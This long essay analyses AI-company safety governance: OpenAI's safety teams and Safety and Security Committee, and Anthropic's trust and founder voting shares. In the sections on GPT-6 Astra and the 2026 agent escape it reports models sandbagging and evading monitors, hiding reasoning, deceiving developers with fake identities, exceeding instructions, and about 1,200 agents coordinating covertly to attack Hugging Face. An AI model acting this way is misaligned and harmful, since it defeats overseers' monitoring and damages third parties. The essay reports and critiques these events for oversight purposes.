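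An OpenAI spokesperson denied the Financial Times report, telling The Next Web that the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The day before, Constantin (2026) had repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Constantin conceded in an update that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then.

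Both sides agree that senior staff now divide the work by subject, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether these people still form a team. This is partly a dispute over the word "team", but it also raises the practical question of who has an overview of all the work. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now does, whereas OpenAI's reply implies that Jain does.

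Suppose the cybersecurity lead finds that a new model is fairly good at breaking into networks, and the self-improvement lead finds that it can work for days without supervision. Each result might fall just short of the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. A model with both abilities could run a long attack by itself, but someone has to consider both results together to see this. Jain could do it, though she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work. The statement Constantin quotes doesn't mention a separate head of Preparedness, the job OpenAI had hired Scandinaro for six months earlier, so outsiders can't tell whether combining such results is anyone's full-time job.

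Constantin treats the timing, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, as the most important part of the story. The timing does look bad, but the change also came weeks after Chen's merger and may simply have been the next step in it.

### Whether safety staff should work inside research

Safety staff who work among researchers can see a model while it is still in training. Tomek Korbak, for example, worked at OpenAI on why its newest models' chain of thought had become harder to monitor. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and safety staff search it for signs of misbehavior. If a training method is making the reasoning less informative, the best remedy is to change the method, which requires access to the training process and colleagues who will listen. A separate team that receives a finished model two weeks before launch can add filters or object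 to the release, but by then it is too late to retrain the model. Chen told Wired that safety work needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

The main argument for a separate team is that safety staff inside research depend on research leaders for pay, promotion and chips. A tester who wants to delay a training run for a month has to persuade a manager whose success depends on that run. Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety, so she can settle a conflict between them without anyone above her hearing about it. If safety had its own head, the two executives would have to take a serious disagreement to the chief executive, and there would at least be a second person who could tell the board. A separate team can also look across every kind of risk, as in the example of the two test results.

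Being a separate team did little to help Superalignment, even though it had its own name, well-known leaders and a public promise of computing power. Its failure shows that leaders can withhold resources from a separate team. But Superalignment did research and never decided whether a model was safe to release, so its failure does not show that a separate team of testers would be useless.

A company could keep most safety staff inside research and have a small group outside it combine all the test results and report to the board, much as an internal audit unit does. The group would need the raw results, not summaries. This arrangement would duplicate some work and probably irritate the researchers, but these are small drawbacks for a company with OpenAI's budget, and it would keep most of the benefits Chen wants from integration.

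### What departures can prove

People who leave a safety team don't always leave over safety concerns. Weng left to start a company. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew (2026), she feared that ad revenue would give OpenAI strong incentives to override its own rules, which is a worry about governance but hardly about catastrophic risk. Others leave for better pay or family reasons and never say so publicly.

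Turnover is also high throughout the industry. Tech Brew reported in the same month that half of xAI's founders had left, and 10News' *AI safety shake-up* described researchers quitting both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week. Lists of names, including Gizmodo's, cannot show that safety staff leave OpenAI unusually often. That would require comparing their departure rate with that of the company's other researchers or of safety staff elsewhere.

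A departure is better evidence of how a company treats safety when the person who left explains why and had firsthand knowledge. Leike ran the team that he said OpenAI had neglected, though he soon joined a competitor. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued in The Atlantic that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company "has thrived by trial and error", a method that nuclear plants cannot use. He also told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*,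 that OpenAI's culture was broken.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. A complaint about culture is hard to prove or refute because it doesn't identify a rule that anyone broke. But Chen's memo supports part of what Robinson wrote. Even while defending the reorganization, Chen said that release cycles had become much shorter and that this strained the safety work.

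Departures can also do damage regardless of why people leave. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after Leike and Sutskever left, and closed its AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. An organization that takes a function seriously normally keeps it after its head leaves, as companies do with their finance departments.

Dismissals are harder to interpret. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings were not about safety concerns. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

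The three gave their own account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and said he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had opened a sensitive email to an executive. She said she did so by accident, reported it within minutes, and still had access to the inbox only because the IT department had failed to revoke it. OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing.

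OpenAI published no evidence of the violations, so outsiders can't decide who is right. But the disagreement is fairly narrow. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni do not deny dealing extensively with outsiders. They say their jobs required it and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI says the policies were clear. If it had clear written rules at the time, publishing them would settle much of the argument.

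The letter also describes former colleagues who are now afraid to speak. They could be afraid even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, because the remaining staff may not know them. Safety staff are more useful to a board if they will report bad news their managers would rather keep quiet, and they are less likely to do so if they can't tell which conversations might get them fired.

One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR, has not come true so far. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, were starting to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. These assessors don't depend on Glaese for promotion, though they do need OpenAI to give them access.

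### How the teams do on the four questions

OpenAI's safety staff run the tests themselves, so they get better information than anyone else who might check a release. The merger probably improved that information further by involving them earlier in model training. But their findings still have to reach people outside management, and those findings now pass through an executive who is also responsible for research. Balesni said he had discussed his work with board members, but a safeguard should not depend on which employees happen to know a director.

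OpenAI's safety teams have little authority, since the chief executive or his delegate decides on releases and the Safety and Security Committee holds the power to halt one against his wishes. A safety team can influence a decision only if the people above it want to listen, so its influence changes when those people or their views change.

Durability is the teams' greatest weakness. Management created them and has been able to close them, move them or divide their work, in some cases within months of a senior leader leaving. OpenAI publicly pledged computing power to Superalignment, but even that pledge gave the team no way to get the chips.

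OpenAI uses its safety teams, and Robinson's 12 reports show that testing was a routine part of its launches. But according to Fortune, its leaders turned down the Superalignment team's requests for the chips that OpenAI had promised, which was the hardest known test of a safety team's influence. The board could make such promises harder to break by requiring its own approval before management closes a safety team or cuts its computing budget, and by publishing each year how much computing power the safety staff received.

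## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the power to stop a release

OpenAI's managers can reorganize the company's safety teams but not the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial company. The committee can halt a release that the chief executive has approved. Its chair testified in 2026 that the committee had formally asked for delays twice. But the committee depends on the company for most of its information, and nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board.

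### The conditions of the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could review the plan because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. OpenAI changed the plan after pressure from both offices. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the new version, on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

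The commercial company became a public benefit corporation, and the Foundation received a stake of about 26%. The Foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, which carries the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them. New investors can therefore dilute its stake without weakening its control. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, estimates that a funding round in March 2026 may have cut the stake to around 22%.

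The attorneys general also required the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, instead of balancing it against stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain regards this as the most important concession. It goes further than the usual rules for public benefit corporations, and California can take a dispute over the memorandum to court. However, OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security". Releasing a model with a known tendency to deceive users surely does, but giving testers two weeks instead of six might be treated as ordinary scheduling.

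Under the California memorandum, the SSC can require extra safeguards or stop a release altogether, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. This lets the committee act on a danger that the thresholds don't cover. Otherwise, management could answer any objection by pointing out that the model had met those thresholds. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

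The memorandum also required the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether each release needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects. The difference matters most when the committee is short of time, because a launch that needs approval has to wait until the members' questions are answered, while one that doesn't can go ahead without those answers.

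### How GPT-6 Astra reached the public

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after testing it for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main frontier safety framework, defines two levels of such capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra's hacking abilities were Critical. It slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first Critical model, able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them in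 many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, then has to recommend safeguards. It had little written guidance for Astra because the framework, last updated in April 2025, listed no safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI had intended to revise it before building one. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised Astra's protections as a result. The protections were still substantial. OpenAI isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies, monitored its actions and planned to limit its most advanced cybersecurity uses to a group of testers at first. But improvising safeguards leaves more to leaders' judgment than following a standard they wrote before they had a product to launch.

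Altman or his delegate could approve or reject the group's recommendation. The evidence in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) was mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misbehavior by Astra about half as often as by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected. OpenAI pointed out that these failures came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring.

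The chief executive's attitude matters a great deal here, because two sensible people could reach different decisions from these results. One might conclude that a better-behaved model was ready for release. Another might want to restore the monitors' reliability first, because a model's good behavior is hard to confirm once it can hide its reasoning. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) explains that the framework also lets OpenAI "adjust" its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. This gives leaders some room to weaken the requirements, though a cautious chief executive might never use it.

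Altman also let the US government review Astra before release. The government's framework for such reviews can give officials access for up to 30 days, but participation is voluntary, so someone else in his job could have declined. "But we of course did it," Altman said of the review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

The SSC was the last possible check on the release. It could have let the release go ahead, asked for more data or halted it. The *Safety overview* doesn't mention the committee, so readers can't tell from it whether the members reviewed Astra or what they thought of the monitoring results. The committee's extra authority is meant for evidence like these results, since a model can stay within every limit on dangerous capabilities and still be hard to monitor. A month after the launch, Korbak and colleagues, the three safety researchers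 OpenAI had just fired, urged the committee and two other oversight bodies not to let OpenAI make its models any harder to monitor while it relied on monitoring for safety.

In late September, after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). For example, it had created fake identities to deceive developers. Astra often seemed to suspect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. But the result still differs sharply from OpenAI's finding that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorized limits. A committee that saw only OpenAI's tests would have lacked this evidence.

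### What the committee gets to know

To overrule the chief executive sensibly, the committee would need the full test results, including those from tests that staff did not finish. It would also need to know what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether any of its members disagreed, and whether Altman rejected any of the advice. Reports of accidents during development also matter because they show how the safeguards perform outside tests.

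The memorandum guarantees the committee's chair only part of this. He may attend every meeting of the commercial company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, plus any other safety and security information they receive. Helen Toner testified that OpenAI's earlier directors often learned of major developments from Twitter, so this is a large improvement. But the chair is entitled only to what the commercial board receives, so if management keeps an accident from those directors, he has no automatic right to hear about it.

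The committee can ask for more, and it has. The company must also give the Foundation whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. This right is valuable, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence by September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, Lopatto and Field reported. All of those people depend on the company's management for their jobs.

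Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the commercial company, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the Foundation employed safety researchers, so he may have been speaking loosely. It is still an odd description for the Foundation's chairman to give, because the Foundation's committee can overrule the company on safety.

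### The agents that escaped in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July tested this arrangement more severely than any product launch. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events from OpenAI's disclosures, an outside investigation and press reports:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were already communicating on an improvised message board |
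| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| 4 July | The agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then patched |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They stole Hugging Face's internal credentials, copied private code and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests.

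Blocking a release would not have prevented the attack, which happened during testing. But the committee's remit also covers model development, so it could have required OpenAI to suspend the tests after the server crash until the monitors were running. It would have had three days to learn of the crash, understand it and act, which is very little time for part-time directors. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the directors about the earlier warning signs.

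Faster reporting might not have been enough either. The staff who looked into the activity in June thought it was safe to continue, so a prompt report could have wrongly reassured the committee. A rule set in advance would probably work better. For example, the committee could require OpenAI to stop a test whenever agents leave their test environment, and to restart it only after someone outside the team has reviewed the cause.

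OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the attack. This is an appropriate role for the committee, but an awkward one, because the investigation should cover whether the committee itself should have known sooner. In August OpenAI also announced that it was monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests, which fixes one of the most obvious failures.

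Hugging Face was not the only case of late disclosure. OpenAI's agents also gained access to Australian government medical data, and the company seemingly did not tell officials for weeks, according to Jackson. It is not publicly known whether the SSC heard any sooner.

### What the committee has delayed

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". He said that many other times its requests for more data before a final review had ended up delaying a model, and that nobody had pushed back. He was under oath and had firsthand knowledge, but OpenAI's side had called him as a witness.

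The testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. Waiting three days for a missing document and waiting two months for engineers to fix a dangerous flaw would both count as delays. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse. Even so, the requests for more data are encouraging, because they suggest that the members noticed gaps in what management had given them.

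Kolter testified two months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Since then OpenAI has slowed Astra's development, paused other training and, in late September, dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions when pursuing a task.

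Dropping this release is fairly strong evidence of revealed commitment to safety. The news came out the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson mentions the suspicion that OpenAI wanted to generate excitement, but notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

As far as the public record shows, though, management made all of these decisions. The committee may have pressed for some of them privately. Its power may also have an effect without being formally used, if managers withdraw a model because they expect the committee to block it. If the committee had no part in the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, the outcome depended on Altman and his executives, and different executives could have released the model. The committee would then have had to block the launch over management's objections, which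 it is not publicly known to have ever done.

### Who sits on the committee

Altman had left the SSC by September 2024, according to *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. Its members at that time were Kolter, the chair; Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. All four were still directors of the Foundation two years later. Under the 2025 conditions, the chair may not sit on the commercial company's board, and Kolter does not.

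Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, six days after Astra's release. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. The Foundation says he will recuse himself in that role from everything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government can no longer use his expertise for some of its most relevant work.

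Christiano's views on the danger are unusually specific for a director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply an average risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years, so he expects the danger to grow. He called them subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

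He gave two main reasons. The first was that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without people, which could speed up progress enormously. The second was that developers train their agents to earn as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thought recent incidents showed that this second danger was no longer theoretical. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

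Someone with these beliefs should be willing to accept a long delay for even a modest reduction in risk. But Christiano has only one vote on the committee. He wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and he asked the public to judge AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. Almost nothing about the committee's decisions is public, so it does poorly by that standard.

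### Directors with two seats

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, thinks the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did. But she worries about the shared directors, and told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

OpenAI can reply that these directors have no legal conflict of duty on safety. They owe their loyalty to the mission on the Foundation's board, and must consider only the mission in safety decisions on the company's board. The memorandum also requires annual training on their duties. Shared directors have some practical value too, because they learn about the company's plans at its board meetings and can act on a safety problem from either board.

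This addresses directors' duties well but their interests less well. Not For Private Gain counted six directors, including Altman, as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, out of the ten on the board before Christiano joined. D'Angelo's company Quora is a major customer, and Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. A director who sincerely tries to consider only the mission can still be more easily persuaded to release a better model if their own business would use it. Anthropic's trust avoids at least part of this problem because its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

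The other reply is that Kolter and Christiano now serve only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation was required to have a second director of this kind within a year, and Christiano's appointment met that condition about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the deal's first year, calls this the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move after the summer's incidents. The timing supports that suspicion, but OpenAI could have met the condition with a much less outspoken director.

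Two directors out of eleven are also too few to protect the committee from the rest of the board. Boards normally choose the members of their own committees, and nothing in the memorandum guarantees that Kolter will remain chair. The Foundation's board could also give up its Class N stock, and with it the power to appoint the company's directors. It would have to notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control, and must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but no power to veto the change. Neither OpenAI nor the attorney general can end the memorandum alone, which makes the committee harder to abolish than one created by a board resolution.

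A hostile majority could weaken the committee more quietly by appointing members who rarely object. The Foundation could make that harder by giving a majority of the committee's seats to directors who serve only on its own board. If the three other members from 2024 still serve alongside Kolter and Christiano, replacing one of those three with such a director would be enough.

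## Anthropic's trust, its founders' votes and its stock market listing

Most of the people who oversee OpenAI from its nonprofit also sit on the company's board, whereas the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have no seats on Anthropic's board and no financial stake in the company. The trustees elect four of its seven directors. When Anthropic joined the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, its founders gained a special share that gives them most of the votes on nearly everything else shareholders decide. The four directors elected by the trust can outvote the founders on the board if all four seats are filled and they vote together. The founders can apparently overrule the trust, but only with the employees' help.

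### How the trust works

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it set up the trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained that this was not enough, because the legal form makes directors accountable to no one outside the company except stockholders. Directors who want to keep their seats usually have to satisfy whoever elects them, so Anthropic gave a group with no money at stake the power to elect most of the board.

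The trust exercises this power through a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no right to profits. Lawyers who worked on the design explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the number of directors the trust elects would rise gradually. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Its other directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Jay Kreps. Kreps resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops. The trust therefore seems to have had four directors for only about a month.

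Trustees serve one-year terms, and the trustees themselves elect their successors. Neither the shareholders nor the chief executive gets a vote, at least under the rules Anthropic has described. The trust has five places, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed four trustees in late October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
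- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October 2026.

Turnover among the trustees is high. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had become a trustee, but he was not on the October list. Half the trustees on that list had served for less than five months.

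None of the four trustees became known for work on AI safety, although Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, puts AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust should have. After a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The lack of safety expertise matters less than it would on a committee that reviews models, because the trustees' main job is to choose directors. But they also have to notice when those directors are wrong about a dangerous model, which is hard without somebody who can interpret the test results.

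### What the listing added

In August 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* revealed that the founders would get extra votes, which Anthropic's leaders had never had before. The prospectus, which Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
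| A | Public investors, and the founders as individuals | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company that the founders own, called Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

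The single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Issuing more stock cannot dilute those votes. Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two of those directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president, and investors who held preferred stock elected the third. The listing therefore gave the founders control of the investors' seat but did not change the trust's four seats.

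Founder LLC has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority how to vote the share, so any four can control the vote, as *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) pointed out. The founders' power therefore depends less on one person than it would if Dario Amodei held the share alone, though he and his sister have two of the four votes needed. Ben Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member, but the company told Dina (2026) for *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

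The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their share of the company. Each of the seven holds about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so the founders together own about 10%. If they all gave away 80% of their holdings, as they have pledged, they would own about 2% of Anthropic and still cast 50.1% of the general vote.

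The stated reason for this is that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters story republished in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). They may well be, since they started the company and wrote the mission. But this is a reason to trust particular people, and Anthropic's trust was meant to make the company's direction depend less on who they were.

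### Three votes

The hypothetical decisions below show how the two powers interact. In each one, the board has all seven members, and the trust's four directors vote as a group unless stated otherwise.

#### The founders and the trust's directors agree

Suppose a new model is ready for sale, but the whole board wants to hold it back for three months because it is too good at breaking into computer networks. Large investors oppose the delay, so they nominate their own candidates for the board and ask shareholders to back an immediate launch.

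According to the prospectus, the trust and the founders can together elect every director, and investors who hold Class A shares generally cannot change the result of any stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote". These investors can sell their shares or sue, though the Delaware court's 2026 decision on MPower Financing suggests that a lawsuit would be difficult to win.

The investors would be just as powerless if the board had agreed to release the model too early, because the structure protects any decision that the trust's directors and the founders agree on.

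#### They disagree over a release

Suppose the founders' three directors want to launch the model at once, and the trust's four want eight more weeks of testing. The founders' 50.1% does not help them, because shareholders do not vote on releases. The trust's directors win by four votes to three. Their majority comes from the prospectus, and the board's power to direct management comes from Delaware's corporation law. If Dario Amodei launched the model anyway, the board could dismiss him as chief executive, though the founders could keep him as one of their three directors.

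The trustees cannot order the delay themselves. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but the trust has to act through directors. According to Popular AI, the prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Once elected, directors are also free to disagree with the people who chose them.

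If one of the four sided with the founders, the launch would go ahead by four votes to three. The trust could then remove that director and elect someone else. It would need a replacement ready, because an empty seat would leave the board split three to three. Under the certificate of incorporation that loops read in October, the chief executive breaks ties, provided he is a director and has no conflict of interest. He would presumably vote for the launch.

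Anthropic was in this position in early October. Jay Kreps's seat was vacant, so Dario Amodei would have decided a disagreement along these lines. loops expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again just before the listing, so the rule on ties may have changed since. But the prospectus still defines the trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized" members, a count that includes empty seats, so the trust has to keep its seats filled to have a majority of the directors actually serving.

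#### The founders want to change the trust

In this case the founders are tired of being outvoted. They propose that the trust elect two directors instead of four, and the trustees refuse.

The founders cannot change the structure alone, even with 50.1% of the general vote. Stokel-Walker notes that changes need substantial agreement from several parties. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees vote through their Class E stock, which exists for a few protected matters of this kind. On this reading, the trust keeps its four seats unless the founders persuade the employees to vote with them.

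Whether that is much of an obstacle depends on how independent the employees are. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Sam Altman out of the company, and Anthropic's founders could probably count on considerable loyalty too. Employees also own stock, so a trust that kept delaying products would cost them money. But many people joined Anthropic because of its reputation for caution, and they might refuse to weaken the trust that is supposed to protect it. A vote would at least force the founders to explain themselves to several thousand employees, some of whom would talk to reporters.

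Outside shareholders have even less chance of removing the trust. In its early account of the trust, Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. A 2024 analysis, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found the voting thresholds for such changes in the company's charter. By October 2026 the charter had no such override. In it, loops found only a way to convert Class T stock into ordinary shares with the trust's consent, and inferred that any means of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement. Since the listing, all other shareholders together have held less than half of the general vote, so they cannot form a supermajority without the founders.

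### When founders leave, die or cannot agree

As founders die or leave Founder LLC, control passes to those who remain. If four of the seven were gone, two of the remaining three could direct 50.1% of the general vote. A founder can stay in the group after selling or donating nearly all their shares. Lichtenberg calculates that founders could give away 98% of their shares and keep their say.

The members might also fail to reach a majority, for instance if six members split evenly. The Class F share then votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, so the Class A majority prevails. This is the only situation in which public investors can decide a contested vote while the founders' share exists, and the founders can avoid it by compromising with one another.

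The founders' share could last thirty years, but it disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the LLC for 90 days. Class T has no expiry date, so the trust would then be the most powerful body in the company, with a lasting majority of the board's seats. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

Public shareholders would then choose who holds the other three seats, but only gradually. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, the board would divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors would face election in any year. That would make it hard for a hostile buyer to take over the board. Most large American companies have abandoned this system because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders, an effect Anthropic evidently wants.

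The prospectus also covers the possibility that somebody with no duty to Anthropic's mission gets hold of the Class T stock. The directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit, but those rules alone would be a weak replacement for the trust.

### Objections to the design

The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that this could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The concern about their independence is weaker now, because the trustees choose one another and Shah is the only one of the original five on the October list. But trustees tend to choose people they know and respect, so the founders' early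 choices may still affect who gets invited.

The founders also have a role in selecting directors. Nasdaq normally requires a committee of independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a company if one group controls the election of its board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust, which is meant as a safeguard against management, has that control. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder and executive, on its nominating and governance committee. The trust still elects its own four directors, so the harm is probably small, but she could influence which names reach the trustees.

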